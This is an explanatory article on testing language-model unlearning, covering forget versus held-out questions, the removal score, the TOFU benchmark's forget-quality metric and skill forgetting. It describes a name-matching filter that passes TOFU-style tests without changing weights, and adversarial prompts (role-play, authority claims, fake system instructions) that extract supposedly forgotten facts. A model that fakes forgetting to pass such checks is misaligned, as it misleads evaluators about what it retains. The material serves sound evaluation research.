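# Testing Unlearning on the Forget Set and on Held-Out Questions

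## What unlearning removes, and how far the test can lie from it

Machine unlearning is a family of techniques for making a trained machine-learning model lose a chosen part of what it learned while keeping the rest. Cao and Yang introduced the term in 2015. Most of the early work was motivated by privacy law, above all the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, which gives people a right to have organisations erase their personal data. A record is easy to erase from a database, but training spreads its influence over a great many weights. Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, explain that nobody can cleanly locate one training example among those weights and remove it. The safe course is to train a new model without the record. For a large language model, which learns to predict text from an enormous body of writing, this is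 far too expensive to do on request. Unlearning methods therefore adjust the existing model's weights, usually through a short extra round of training.

Developers now also want language models to lose toxic language, the contents of copyrighted novels, or knowledge that could help somebody build a biological weapon. Such a body of knowledge has no file to delete, so the developer has to represent it with examples. The forget set is the collection of texts or question-answer pairs on which the unlearning method runs; when it consists of documents, it is also called the forget corpus. The target knowledge is what the developer wants removed, and it may be much broader than the forget set. The retain set is material used to preserve, or to check, the abilities that the model should keep. *What Was Once Learned May Need to Be Unlearned* (2026), a paper on outdated programming interfaces, concludes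 that how a developer builds the forget data determines what anyone can expect the method to remove.

In the literature, "forget set" can also mean the questions that test for forgetting, as it does in *Position* (Thaker, Hu and colleagues, 2024). The paper surveyed 72 papers from 2024 on language-model unlearning and found that 82% evaluated their methods with one group of questions about what the model should forget and another about what it should retain. Using one name for both the training material and the test questions makes it easy to overlook whether the two are the same items.

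### Four methods

Training a language model means lowering its loss, a number that is high when the model gives the training text a low probability. Gradient ascent instead raises the loss on the forget set. Used alone, it tends to wreck the model. In *Negative Preference Optimization*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) saw general performance fall quickly to zero and the output turn to gibberish, which they call catastrophic collapse. To counter this, gradient difference also lowers the loss on the retain set.

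Zhang and colleagues' remedy is negative preference optimization (NPO), which trains the model to give forget-set answers a lower probability than the original model does. The training has less effect on an answer once that answer has become improbable. Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) works on the model's activations, the internal numbers it computes as it processes text. *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026) summarises RMU as pushing the activations on forget-set text towards a random vector while keeping those on retain-set text close to the original model's.

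### Five distances

In ordinary machine learning, researchers set some data aside before training and test on it afterwards. Jia, Li and colleagues (2025) observe in *The Erasure Illusion* that unlearning has no natural held-out set. The forget set is the material to remove, and usually nobody has defined what counts as close to it, so whoever runs the test has to choose how far it should be from the forget set.

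A developer might want a model to forget the Challenger disaster, the break-up of a US space shuttle in January 1986, and build the forget set from questions about one encyclopaedia article. The test could then be any of the following.

1. The same items. The evaluator puts the forget-set questions to the model again, word for word. This is same-item testing.
2. Paraphrases of those items. The question about how long the flight lasted comes back in other words, or as a sentence with a blank to fill.
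3. New questions about the same facts. Peleg, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly*, use two sorts. A reversed question supplies the answer, 73 seconds after liftoff, and asks which shuttle broke apart then. An indirect question leaves out the shuttle's name and asks about the disaster of January 1986, so that the model has to work out which event that was before it can give the time.
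4. Other facts from the same source. The article also names the crew, say, and the developer left those questions out of the forget set.
5. Questions on the subject from another source. Somebody who never saw the article writes an exam on the disaster. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, set up their test of hazardous knowledge along these lines: academics and consultants wrote four-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry, so that the target is a subject and not a list of documents.

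Everything on the list after the same items counts as held-out testing, which means testing on questions about the target subject that played no part in the unlearning. The list's order is only rough, because an exam writer who never saw the article may still ask about the 73 seconds, and that question would then test a fact in the forget set. Researchers also differ over how much of the list a method has to cover. *LACUNA* (Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues, 2026) gives four criteria for unlearning: the effect on the forget set itself, generalization to unseen but similar prompts such as paraphrases, preservation of other abilities, and efficiency. The generalization criterion covers the paraphrases but leaves open whether a method should also remove the crew's names.

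Writers often use "in-distribution" loosely for some part of this list, sometimes to mean same-item testing. In ordinary machine-learning usage, though, a distribution is the source of the examples, and new examples from that source are in-distribution even if the model never trained on them. By that standard, the held-out questions about the crew are as in-distribution as the forget set. Thaker and colleagues concede that the term is hard to define for language and apply it to harmless, coherent questions that stay on the benchmark's topic.

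In *Unlearning in- vs. out-of-distribution data in LLMs under gradient-based methods*, Baluta, Lamblin and colleagues (2024) use "in-distribution" and "out-of-distribution" in another sense, to describe whether the forget data resemble the rest of the training data. They found that gradient ascent needed more steps to unlearn unusual data but did little harm to the model's performance, whereas unlearning typical data quickly damaged it. Their result concerns which data to forget, not where to test.

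### Whether a held-out fact ought to go

If the model still names the crew after unlearning, the unlearning may or may not have failed, depending on the developer's goal. Jia and colleagues distinguish two goals. Data-level unlearning aims for a model that behaves as if it had never trained on particular data. Knowledge-level unlearning aims to remove a body of knowledge, whatever data it came from.

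Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction in their position paper *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, and would use the word "unlearning" only for the knowledge-level task. Their example is a model that has learned to classify shapes, with a forget set of two circles and a star. A model retrained without those three items still gets the two circles right, because its training data contains plenty of other circles, but it gets the star wrong, because the data contains few other stars. Perfect data-level unlearning would give the same results as this retrained model. Perfect knowledge-level unlearning of "circles and stars" would make the model fail on every circle and star, whether or not it is in the forget set.

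Data-level unlearning has an exact definition. Let $D$ be the training data and $S$ the forget set. Retraining on $D$ without $S$ gives slightly different weights each time because of random choices during training, and so does unlearning. Unlearning succeeds if the two procedures produce nearly the same distribution of models. This means that for any set of models, the probability that either procedure produces a model in the set is at most $e^{\varepsilon}$ times the other's probability, plus a small allowance $\delta$. For knowledge-level unlearning, Triantafillou and colleagues instead compare with a model trained without $S^{\text{full}}$, which is every example of the concept in the training data. The forget set is a sample of $S^{\text{full}}$, and if it contains every example, the two definitions are the same.

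Triantafillou and colleagues take the notion of cross-influence from earlier work. The cross-influence of a training example on another question is the change in the probability of answering that question correctly when the example is left out of training. Suppose models trained with the forget set name the crew correctly 70% of the time, and models trained without it do so 65% of the time. Data-level unlearning should then lower the score by only five points. Lowering it to the level of guessing would be an error, because the standard for data-level unlearning is the retrained reference model, which would still usually answer correctly. Knowledge-level unlearning, however, fails if the score stays much above guessing. The same logic applies to the forget set, where a retrained model may answer some items correctly from what it learned elsewhere.

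Retraining is therefore a standard for removing the data's influence, but not for preventing a model from producing certain outputs. In an example from Bogen and colleagues, a developer removes every copyrighted image of Spiderman from the training data, but the new model might still produce a picture that resembles him, because such models generalize beyond their training data. Some benchmarks take their target from a model retrained without the forget set and others don't; *Forget What Comes Next* (2026) lists a number of them and marks those that do.

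Unlearning at the knowledge level is hard to specify because the same examples can fit several concepts. Two circles and a star might stand for "circles and stars", for "shapes", or for something narrower than either. *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) notes that requests to remove everything about a particular person or thing usually shrink, in practice, to a set of sample texts about it. Even when the subject is clear, its boundary may not be. *To Forget or Not?* (2024) gives the example of the novelist J.K. Rowling, where the model should forget where she lives but still know the title of her best-known work. A test that counted the title as leftover knowledge would penalise correct behaviour. Anyone who runs a held-out test at the knowledge level therefore needs to show that its questions fall inside the target, and the further the questions are from the forget set,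 the stronger that argument has to be.

### The removal score and the generalization gap

Accuracy after unlearning is hard to interpret by itself. A model that guesses on four-choice questions scores 25%, so a score of 30% means something close to complete loss, while 30% on open questions, where blind guessing earns almost nothing, means that a good deal survives. The starting point matters as well. The removal score corrects for both by giving the share of above-chance accuracy that unlearning took away:

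$$\text{removal score} = \frac{\text{accuracy before} - \text{accuracy after}}{\text{accuracy before} - \text{chance}}$$

A removal score of 0% means no change, and 100% means accuracy has dropped to the level of guessing. The generalization gap is the removal score on the forget set minus the removal score on held-out questions.

In an invented example, a model answers four-choice questions, so chance accuracy is 25%. Unlearning lowers its accuracy from 80% to 30% on the forget set and from 76% to 58% on held-out questions about the same subject. The model loses 50 of its 55 points above chance on the forget set, a removal score of 91%, but only 18 of 51 on the held-out questions, a removal score of 35%. The generalization gap is therefore 56 points. A developer who tested only the forget set would report that the knowledge was almost gone, although the model keeps about two-thirds of its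 above-chance accuracy on the held-out questions.

These figures are subject to sampling error. With 200 questions in each set, the standard error is about 3.2 points for an accuracy of 30% and about 3.5 points for an accuracy of 58%. Dividing by the points above chance increases the error to about 6 points for the removal score on the forget set and 8 points for the score on the held-out questions. This calculation treats the accuracies before and after unlearning as independent, which probably overstates the error a little because both are measured on the same questions. The gap between the two scores then has a standard error of about 10 points and a 95% interval of roughly 36 to 75 points. The gap in this invented example is far too large to be noise, but with sets of this size a gap of 15 points could easily be noise.

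The removal score is even less reliable if the 200 questions are ten rewordings of each of 20 facts. The model will tend to get all ten right or all ten wrong, so the effective sample size is closer to 20 than to 200. Held-out questions are also nearly useless for measuring what the model lost if it could barely answer them before unlearning, because the score's denominator is then small. At a starting accuracy of 35%, a sampling error of 3.5 points in the accuracy after unlearning becomes an error of 35 points in the removal score.

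The removal score can also exceed 100% when accuracy drops below chance. This is closer to retaining the knowledge than to forgetting it thoroughly, because a model must still distinguish the right option from the others to avoid it more often than a random guesser would.

The gap is calculated from scores on a model's answers, so it can't show whether the information is still in the weights. Boglioni and colleagues trained models to store the personal details of synthetic individuals in a known portion of their weights, then ran current unlearning methods on them. The models' answers suggested strong forgetting, but the methods had mostly changed the wrong weights, and attacks designed to recover the details succeeded. A small gap also doesn't prove that unlearning worked. After a catastrophic collapse of the kind that Zhang and colleagues describe, a model fails on the forget set, the held-out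 questions and everything else, so its generalization gap is close to zero. Only the score on the retain set reveals the collapse.

### Why forgetting may stop at the forget set

The training objective of these methods gives a first reason to expect a gap. For gradient ascent, *TOFU* (2024), a benchmark paper built on fictitious authors, tells the optimiser to raise the mean loss of the forget-set items. With $n$ items $x_1, \dots, x_n$ in the forget set, that is

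$$\frac{\ell_w(x_1) + \ell_w(x_2) + \dots + \ell_w(x_n)}{n}$$

where $\ell_w(x_i)$ is the loss on one item for a model with weights $w$. A question outside the forget set contributes no term. If the optimiser finds weights that make the exact forget-set strings improbable and leave everything else alone, it has done all that the formula asks for. The other methods share this feature. The forget term of NPO depends on the ratio between the current and the original probability of each forget-set answer, and on nothing beyond those answers. RMU compares activations instead of answers, but computes its forget term only on forget-set text. In gradient difference the retain term can even pull the other way, because it rewards the model for getting retain-set text right, some of which may lie close to the target.

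Triantafillou and colleagues compare this problem to overfitting, in which a model fits its training examples but does badly on new ones. Just as training on a finite set of examples may or may not generalize beyond them, a knowledge-level method applied to a finite forget set may or may not remove the underlying knowledge beyond those examples.

Yet unlearning can also affect text outside the forget set. A question and its paraphrase activate many of the same internal features, so a weight change that disrupts one will often disrupt the other. Baluta and colleagues found a version of this with gradient ascent, which also unlearned training examples similar to the forget set but barely affected similar examples from outside the training data. They give this as the reason performance suffers when the forget data are typical of the training data.

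*Hidden not Deleted* (2026) isolates a related mechanism in a network where each effect can be measured separately. When two features overlap in the network's internal geometry, training on the other outputs can weaken a feature even though the loss has no term for that feature's own output. The experiment shows that weakening can spread this way, but not how strongly it does so in a full-size language model.

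Nothing in the mechanism confines forgetting to the target. Peleg and colleagues unlearned the Challenger disaster and then asked which letter in the word "Challenger" is the first to appear a second time. The original model answered correctly. When the word occurred only in the forget set of the training data, five of the six unlearning methods produced a model that gave a wrong answer or nonsense. Features shared between questions can therefore spread forgetting to an indirect question about the disaster, where the developer wants it, and to a spelling puzzle, where it damages the model. Which effect is larger has to be measured for each method and dataset.

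### Other reasons for a high held-out score

A high score on held-out questions does not always mean that the method failed to generalize from the forget set, because the forget set may never have contained the facts being tested. Developers often cannot see what a model was trained on, so a removal request can omit facts that the model memorized and include others that it was never trained on. *Confess What You Know* (2026) calls this mismatch forget-set misalignment. If the model retains an omitted fact, that shows little about how well the method works on the data it receives, but it may show a great deal about whether the developer has achieved the wider aim.

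The model may also infer the answer from facts that unlearning was not meant to remove. Challenger broke apart about a minute after liftoff, so a model that has lost the date of the disaster but still has the date of the launch can infer the first from the second. Researchers call this leakage between facts, where learning one fact helps the model answer a question about another. Peleg and colleagues treat it as a reason to include questions that need several steps of reasoning, because rewording the original question will not reveal it. Multiple-choice tests add a milder form, in which general knowledge lets the model rule out implausible options and guess among the rest.

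Finally, the retain set may teach the fact that the method is meant to remove. A developer who wants to protect knowledge of the shuttle programme might include a general history of it, which will mention 1986, so the method trains both against the fact and for it. Thaker and colleagues point out that if some retain-set questions are correlated with the data to unlearn, effective unlearning ought to lower the retain score, so a benchmark that rewards a high one is rewarding the wrong thing. Building the sets automatically does not solve the problem. Peleg and colleagues criticise a recent benchmark that separates forget from retain material with a model-built graph of facts, because facts from either side can slip into the other. They even say that the retain set defines the effective forget set. Somebody therefore has to search the retain data for the held-out answers before the unlearning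 run, because afterwards the score alone cannot show whether the method missed a fact or the retain set restored it.

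## The TOFU benchmark: tested on the questions that were unlearned

Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University published TOFU, the Task of Fictitious Unlearning, in 2024. In this benchmark, after unlearning, the evaluator asks the model the same questions that the method ran on.

The benchmark consists of 200 invented authors. GPT-4 wrote 20 question-answer pairs about each one, using attributes the researchers had fixed beforehand, such as birthplace, genre and the parents' jobs. An earlier trial without fixed attributes had produced authors born mostly in the 1970s, with book titles full of "echoes", "shadows" and "tides", and a model could guess such regularities without having read about the author. The researchers then fine-tuned two existing language models, continuing their training on all 4,000 pairs. They scored the answers with ROUGE-L recall, roughly the share of the reference answer's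 words that the model reproduces in the right order. Fine-tuning raised the score of one of them, Llama-2-7B, from 0.36 to 0.98. The starting score is well above zero because the answers repeat much of the wording of the questions.

An unlearning method must then make the model forget 1%, 5% or 10% of the authors, which is 2, 10 or 20 people and 40, 200 or 400 questions. The model should still know about all the other authors.

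### How forget quality is computed

TOFU's main measure of forgetting, called forget quality, compares the unlearned model with a reference model, which is the same base model fine-tuned only on the authors to be kept. Making the reference takes little compute because only the fine-tuning is repeated, and published references are now available. *Preserving Utility in Continual LLM Unlearning via Orthogonal Projections* (2026), for instance, uses them for the 5% split. Computing forget quality takes five steps.

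1. The evaluator takes a question from the forget set, word for word. One of the TOFU questions asks what genre Carmen Montenegro predominantly writes in.
2. For each question, GPT-4 has supplied a paraphrase of the true answer (her "primary literary genre is Historical Fiction") and five false answers built on the same template, such as one that gives her genre as Romance. The evaluator uses a paraphrase because fine-tuning inflates the probability of the exact wording in the training data.
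3. The evaluator computes how probable the model finds each answer, with a correction for length, and divides the average for the false answers by the figure for the true one. The result is the truth ratio.
4. Both the unlearned model and the reference go through this for every question in the forget set, which gives two collections of truth ratios.
5. A Kolmogorov-Smirnov test compares the collections. It looks for the largest gap $D$ between their cumulative distributions and converts it into a p-value, and this p-value is the forget quality.

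With $q$ for the question, $\tilde{a}$ for the paraphrased true answer, $\hat{a}$ for a false one and $|a|$ for the length of an answer, the truth ratio is

$$R_{\text{truth}} = \frac{\frac{1}{5}\sum_{\hat{a}} P(\hat{a}\mid q)^{1/|\hat{a}|}}{P(\tilde{a}\mid q)^{1/|\tilde{a}|}}$$

Suppose a model that has learned Montenegro's genre assigns a probability of 0.6 to the true answer and an average of 0.12 to the false ones. Its truth ratio is 0.12/0.6 = 0.2. A model never trained on facts about her might assign 0.3 and 0.27, for a ratio of 0.9.

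A forget quality near zero means that the test easily distinguishes the unlearned model from the reference. When *TOFU* compared the fully fine-tuned Llama model with the reference on the 10% split, the p-value was appropriately low, at about $2 \times 10^{-19}$. Reference models fine-tuned on different retain sets, compared on authors in neither set, gave appropriately high values, between 0.77 and 0.99.

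Intermediate values of forget quality are harder to interpret, because a p-value depends on the number of questions as well as on the size of the difference. When both collections hold $n$ ratios and the gap between them is $D$, the paper's formula for the test reduces to $p = 2e^{-nD^2}$. A gap of 0.2 gives a forget quality of 0.40 on the 40 questions of the 1% split, 0.0007 on 200 questions and about $2 \times 10^{-7}$ on 400. In *Can LLMs Truly Forget?*, Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues (2026) tested SPUL, a method that adds a learned prompt and leaves the weights unchanged. Its forget quality fell from 0.266 to 0.006 and then to 0.001 as the forget set grew, which they describe as a collapse. By the formula, however, those values correspond to gaps of roughly 0.22, 0.17 and 0.14, so forget quality fell because the larger splits had more questions, not because the gap widened.

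A broken model can also score well on forget quality. If it produces gibberish, it may assign equally low probabilities to true and false answers, so its truth ratios resemble those of a model never trained on the author. The benchmark therefore also reports model utility, which combines nine scores on the retained authors, real authors and general facts using a harmonic mean, so that one score near zero makes the overall number low.

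The TOFU paper tested four simple unlearning methods, including gradient ascent and gradient difference, and its results show why forget quality and model utility need to be measured together. On the 1% split, the Llama models kept their utility, but their forget quality never rose above 0.01. On larger splits, some models reached a high forget quality but were useless by then; one answered a question about an author's future plans with "running running running". Gradient difference also did more damage to subjects closer to the forgotten authors. Scores dropped sharply on the retained authors, less on real authors, and hardly at all on general facts.

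### The case for testing on the forget set

This design suits data-level unlearning well. Any influence the data still has on the model should show most clearly on the data itself. Because the author profiles are fictional, the model cannot have learned about them anywhere else, so a correct answer after unlearning must come from the data's remaining influence or a lucky guess. The reference model also makes it possible to measure how much forgetting is enough, rather than argue about it.

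TOFU also avoids the usual conflict between data-level and knowledge-level goals. The paper describes its aim as entity-level forgetting, meaning that the model should lose everything about a person, and the 20 pairs are everything the model ever read about that person. In Triantafillou and colleagues' terms, the forget set contains every example of the concept, so the two definitions of success coincide. Removing a real person from a real model is much harder, because the developer's forget set will probably miss some documents about that person.

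The forget set covers all the facts but not all the ways of asking for them, and the forget quality metric rewords only the answers. The TOFU paper warns that an algorithm might change the model's output only around a particular query, "creating a false promise of unlearning", but the benchmark's forget-set test has no reworded questions to detect this.

### A filter that passes without unlearning

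Thaker and colleagues built a simple demonstration of what such a test can miss. GPT-4 was instructed to put the author's full name in every question when it wrote TOFU, and the name appears in the question or answer of almost every pair. Thaker and colleagues therefore wrote a filter that searches the question and the model's response for the full name of any author in the forget set. When the filter finds one, it replaces the response with "I'm sorry, I can't answer that." and leaves the model's weights unchanged.

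The filter abstained on 100% of the forget questions in the 1% and 5% splits and 99.7% in the 10% split, where one pair got through because it gave only the author's surname. It let through every correct answer about the retained authors. It can't harm the questions about real authors and world facts, since no TOFU author appears in them.

A held-out question would expose the filter if the name appeared in neither the question nor the answer. One of Montenegro's books is *Venom in the Veins*, so someone could ask what genre its author writes in, or what the father of the novelist born in Santiago in 1977 did for a living. The answers, historical fiction and optometry, don't contain the name, so the filter would let them through. The questions about the Challenger disaster that leave out the shuttle's name work the same way. Reversing a question is not enough, because the filter would find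 the name in the answer to "Who wrote *Venom in the Veins*?"

The filter does not meet TOFU's own standard, which compares the unlearned model with one fine-tuned without the forgotten authors. That retrained model would make something up when asked about them, whereas the filter gives a fixed refusal, and Thaker and colleagues concede that the two do not match. They also note that the truth ratio becomes undefined, because the filter gives zero probability to any answer containing a forgotten author's name. The demonstration applies instead to a common, looser kind of evaluation, which counts how often the model fails to answer forget questions and how often it answers retain questions correctly. *Forget What Comes Next*, for example, measures forgetting on TOFU by how much of the reference answers the model reproduces on the forget questions.

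The survey in the same paper suggests that unlearning research relies heavily on a few tests of this sort. Almost half of the 72 papers surveyed used one or more of five benchmarks, and TOFU and the WMDP benchmark of hazardous knowledge alone accounted for 31%. Papers that used the five most popular forget sets had collected more than 80% of all citations in the sample. The sample comes from a public list of work on language-model unlearning, which may reflect its maintainer's tastes.

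Another of the five is PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset made for training models to behave safely. Unlike TOFU, it comes with a held-out test set, but Thaker and colleagues cite two papers that claimed success based only on the items they had trained on. This is harder to defend than TOFU's practice because a TOFU forget set contains everything there is to forget about an author, while a list of harmful prompts is only a sample of those people might write. A model that has stopped responding badly to the sample may still respond badly to other harmful prompts.

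Thaker and colleagues also found that a method can do well on the original questions but worse when those questions are combined, even with their wording unchanged. They joined two TOFU questions into one prompt, the first about a forgotten author and the second about a retained one. A model fine-tuned without the forgotten author invented an answer to the first question and got the second right, which is the correct behaviour. A model trained to answer forget questions with phrases such as "I'm not sure" refused the whole prompt. ECO, which uses a classifier to spot forget questions, answered both correctly, including the one about the forgotten author. On the 10% split, both methods scored much lower on questions about retained authors when these were paired with forget questions. Gradient ascent's score stayed about the same, but it was lower to begin with.

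### The same facts in other forms

A milder change alters only the form of the question. Joshi, Saha and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust Evaluation of Unlearning in LLMs via Data Transformations*, converted TOFU into multiple-choice questions, sentences with the end missing, analogies and other formats. The models learned and unlearned the facts only as ordinary questions and answers. The figures below are for Llama-2-7B on the 5% split after 24 steps of gradient difference. The last column is a removal score whose baseline is the model's results before it had seen any TOFU data, instead of chance.

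| Test | Before any TOFU training | Before unlearning | After unlearning | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forgotten authors, open questions (ROUGE) | 0.403 | 0.926 | 0.402 | 100% |
| Forgotten authors, four options (accuracy) | 59.0% | 65.0% | 59.5% | 92% |
| Forgotten authors, missing words (probability) | 0.0032 | 0.0181 | 0.0154 | 18% |
| Retained authors, open questions (ROUGE) | 0.397 | 0.938 | 0.423 | 95% |
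| Retained authors, missing words (probability) | 0.0034 | 0.0134 | 0.0166 | none |

The model answers open questions as if it had completely forgotten the ten authors, but it still assigns the missing words almost the same probability as before. The multiple-choice row is not very informative. A model that had never read about these authors picked the right option 59% of the time, presumably because many of the false options are easy to rule out. That leaves only six points for unlearning to remove, or twelve answers out of 200.

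The table shows that the model got open questions about retained authors wrong almost as often as those about the authors it was supposed to forget. It had largely lost the ability to answer questions in this format, and some of its output had decayed into long strings of the word "love". It wrote that sort of nonsense when asked which universities one author, Hina Ameen, had attended, but when given the original answer up to "Geology at", it correctly supplied the University of Cambridge. Part of the difference between the formats therefore comes from damage to question answering, and some of it may come from comparing a word-overlap score with a probability.

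The gap remains where the damage is smaller. After 18 steps of gradient ascent, the same calculation gives a removal score of 72% on open questions about forgotten authors and 27% on open questions about retained ones, while the missing-word test on forgotten authors gives 11%. For Phi-1.5, the other model in the study, 18 steps of gradient ascent gave removal scores of 91% on the open questions and 38% on the missing-word test. The missing-word prompts contain the original question and most of the original answer, so they are closer to the training text than a paraphrase would be. Their results are evidence that the facts survived in the model, but they provide little evidence of how it would respond to an unfamiliar question.

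Testing on plain paraphrases as well has since become fairly common. *SAUL* (2026) gives separate results for original and reworded TOFU questions. For example, one original question asks for the "full name" of an author born in Taipei on a certain date, and the reworded version asks for the "complete name" of a writer from Taipei.

In August 2026, Gupta and colleagues attacked unlearned models with prompts designed to draw out the forgotten answers. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on TOFU and unlearned the 1% split with NPO, RMU, and two relatives of NPO called SimNPO and AltPO. A second language model then wrote prompts targeting the 40 forgotten answers and revised them when they failed. The prompts took eight forms, including role-play, claims of authority and fake system instructions. A third model scored each response from 0 to 1 for how much of the true answer it revealed, and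 anything above 0.2 counted as a success.

| Method | Forget quality | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| NPO | 0.919 | 72.8% |
| SimNPO | 0.999 | 74.7% |
| AltPO | 0.919 | 75.3% |
| RMU | 0.765 | 84.3% |
| No unlearning | – | 87.5% |

These results look very bad for forget quality. The split has only 40 questions, so the largest gap between the two distributions has to exceed about 0.30 before the p-value drops below 0.05, which helps explain how the two columns can both be right. Forget quality also compares probabilities across a set of questions, whereas an attack succeeds or fails on what the model writes in reply to one question.

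The attack rates need some discounting as well. Gupta and colleagues compare them with the model before unlearning, not with one never trained on the two authors, so we can't tell how much a model could reveal by guessing. Their showcase is a prompt that got the SimNPO model to name Kuwait City as the birthplace of Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti, which could be inferred from his surname. The scoring is also generous in places. In a hand check of ten responses, the automatic verdict agreed with a human reader on seven, and one of the errors gave 0.739 to a response that said the author's parents were an architect and a journalist, when they are a florist and a game developer. Other recoveries are much harder to dismiss. For example, the AltPO model reproduced word for word the sentence saying that Al-Kuwaiti had won the Prix Goncourt.

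Many of these attacks reuse the original forget questions. The "direct" form is often just the forget question with an added instruction to answer from the training data, and it succeeded between 77.5% and 82.5% of the time. The paper reports no success rate for the questions without this instruction, so the instruction may have caused the leaks, or the models may already have been leaking in a way that forget quality did not detect.

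Translating the questions, by contrast, produced few leaks. Gupta and colleagues asked the four unlearned models the same 40 questions in German, French, Spanish, Hindi, Chinese, Arabic and Japanese, without any adversarial wording. Of 1,116 responses, 33 (2.95%) counted as leaks. The rate was 10% in German, 5% in Spanish and zero in Arabic, Hindi and Japanese.

This is weak evidence that the forgetting carries across languages. The 1,116 responses come only from the unlearned models, so it is unknown whether the model could answer in Hindi before unlearning. If it couldn't, there was nothing to remove. Leaks were again measured by word overlap, this time above 0.3. A correct answer in Arabic script would score near zero against an English reference, and this artefact would produce roughly the observed ranking of languages.

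### Unlearning part of an author

In all of these tests, the questions were about facts in the forget set. A stricter experiment would unlearn ten of an author's questions and test the model on the other ten. Nobody seems to have published such an experiment on TOFU, although one would be easy to miss in a literature this size.

The closest design is in *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026), which studies how a little harmless further training can bring forgotten answers back. The models first unlearned all the questions about ten authors, and the questions asking for an author's full name were the target. One group of models was then trained on the other questions about the same authors, such as birthplace and occupation, and another on full-name questions about different, retained authors. The paper concludes that the similar sentence pattern mattered more than the shared subject, and its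 subtitle calls syntax the "hidden driver" of unlearning failures. Because every question about the ten authors had been unlearned, the experiment can't show whether unlearning some of an author's facts weakens the rest.

TOFU would need changes before anyone could cleanly split its questions between a forget set and a held-out test, because the 20 question-answer pairs about each author overlap. For example, the answer about how Hina Ameen's parents influenced her career mentions geology, which is also the answer to the question about her genre. If one of these pairs went into the forget set and the other into the test, a correct answer might come from a fact that the method never touched, or a wrong one from a fact that it had effectively unlearned twice. The experimenter would have to divide the facts first and then write the questions.

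The two goals would also conflict again, since data-level unlearning should preserve the ten remaining answers and entity-level forgetting should remove them. *Erasing Without Remembering* (2025) takes the broader view of what a method should remove. On TOFU it tests only rephrased questions, but on a separate set of real facts it expects a model that has unlearned who Prince Charles's son is to be unable to name Prince William's father or give the birthday of Charles's son.

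## Forgetting a skill: training examples against new examples of the same task

A skill, unlike one of TOFU's invented authors, has no complete forget set. A model that can judge whether one sentence follows from another can do so for sentences that nobody has written yet, so the skill survives unless the forgetting spreads to new examples. A tester also can't divide the skill into independent facts and unlearn half of them, because every example draws on the same ability. The usual reference model, retrained without the forget set, may also be unavailable. Triantafillou and colleagues note that general capabilities such as edge detection may arise from many different training examples, which leaves no natural subset to omit.

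Zhang, Choshen and Andreas (2024), in *Unforgettable Generalization in Language Models*, made the clearest comparison so far between forgetting on training examples and forgetting on new examples of the same task. (This Zhang is not the Zhang of the NPO paper.) They consider a skill forgotten when the model does no better than random guessing.

### Training a model to answer at random

The paper mentions 21 multiple-choice tasks but reports results for 19, covering commonsense reasoning, reading comprehension, maths, toxic language and several tests of language understanding. The procedure is the same for each task.

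1. The researchers cut every question down to two options, the right answer and one wrong answer picked at random, so that guessing earns 50%.
2. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on up to 1,000 training questions with the correct answers, to bring the model near its best on the task.
3. They fine-tuned it again on the same questions, but in each pass through the data they chose at random whether to train on the right answer or the wrong one.
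4. They stopped after 100 passes, or earlier if accuracy on the test questions fell below 50%.
5. They measured accuracy on the test questions, leaving out any that also appeared in the training data. The model's answer is the option whose words it finds more probable on average.

The random labels put no pressure on the model to be wrong. Suppose it gives the right option a probability of $p$ and the wrong one $1-p$. Over many passes each option is the target about half the time, so the average loss on the question is roughly

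$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\log p - \tfrac{1}{2}\log(1-p)$$

which is lowest at $p = \tfrac{1}{2}$. The training therefore has a definite end point, unlike gradient ascent, which can keep raising its loss indefinitely.

The paper's main measure, the forget ratio, is the same as the removal score, with chance at 50% and the accuracy after step 2 as the starting point. Accuracy measures only which option the model prefers, so high accuracy after forgetting can hide the loss of nearly all the model's confidence. A model that gave the right answer a probability of 55% on every question would still have an accuracy of 100%.

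### Accuracy on unseen questions

On the training questions, the models ended up giving near-random answers. The paper reports this for the tasks in general but doesn't give an accuracy for each one, so readers can't calculate exact generalization gaps. On unseen questions, the results ranged from complete forgetting to almost none. The table shows accuracy on unseen questions for eight of the 19 tasks after random-label training on 100 or 1,000 examples.

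| Task | What the model has to do | 100 examples | 1,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTE | Judge whether one sentence follows from another | 57% | 50% |
| BoolQ | Answer a yes/no question about a passage | 77% | 50% |
| ARC Challenge | Answer harder school science questions | 66% | 50% |
| PIQA | Pick the sensible way to do a physical task | 71% | 69% |
| SciQ | Answer science questions | 84% | 76% |
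| MultiNLI | Judge how two sentences relate, in varied kinds of text | 61% | 79% |
| ARC Easy | Answer easier school science questions | 84% | 86% |
| WNLI | Judge whether a sentence follows, given an ambiguous pronoun | 97% | 97% |

With 1,000 examples, accuracy on unseen questions fell to 50% on eight of the 19 tasks and stayed above 75% on seven. Forgetting generalized on RTE but barely did on ARC Easy, where the model still answered 86% of new questions correctly. The removal score for ARC Easy is at most 28%, because even a model that started at 100% accuracy would have lost only 14 of the 50 points above chance. If accuracy on the training questions was at chance, the generalization gap was at least 72 points.

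Fine-tuning on the same questions with their correct answers had raised accuracy on unseen questions for nearly every task. For ARC Easy, however, training on them with random labels was not enough to unteach the task. On some tasks, accuracy after forgetting stayed higher than before any fine-tuning, so the random labels did not fully undo the earlier improvement.

Training stopped the first time test accuracy fell below 50%, so the unseen questions helped decide when the run ended. A 50% entry means that accuracy reached chance at some point in the 100 passes, and it might have risen again had training continued. This rule makes the method look more effective, because a model hovering around 53% will probably dip below 50% eventually. It can't explain the high scores, since those models completed all 100 passes without reaching chance. They might have reached it at a higher learning rate,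 but the researchers deliberately chose a low one because a high enough rate always causes forgetting, presumably of much else too.

A developer could not have predicted how easily a task would be forgotten from its type. The paper's summary describes entailment tasks (deciding whether one sentence follows from another) as easy to forget and commonsense and science questions as hard. But in the full list, the entailment tasks MultiNLI and WNLI kept 79% and 97%, while ARC Challenge, a science test, fell to 50%.

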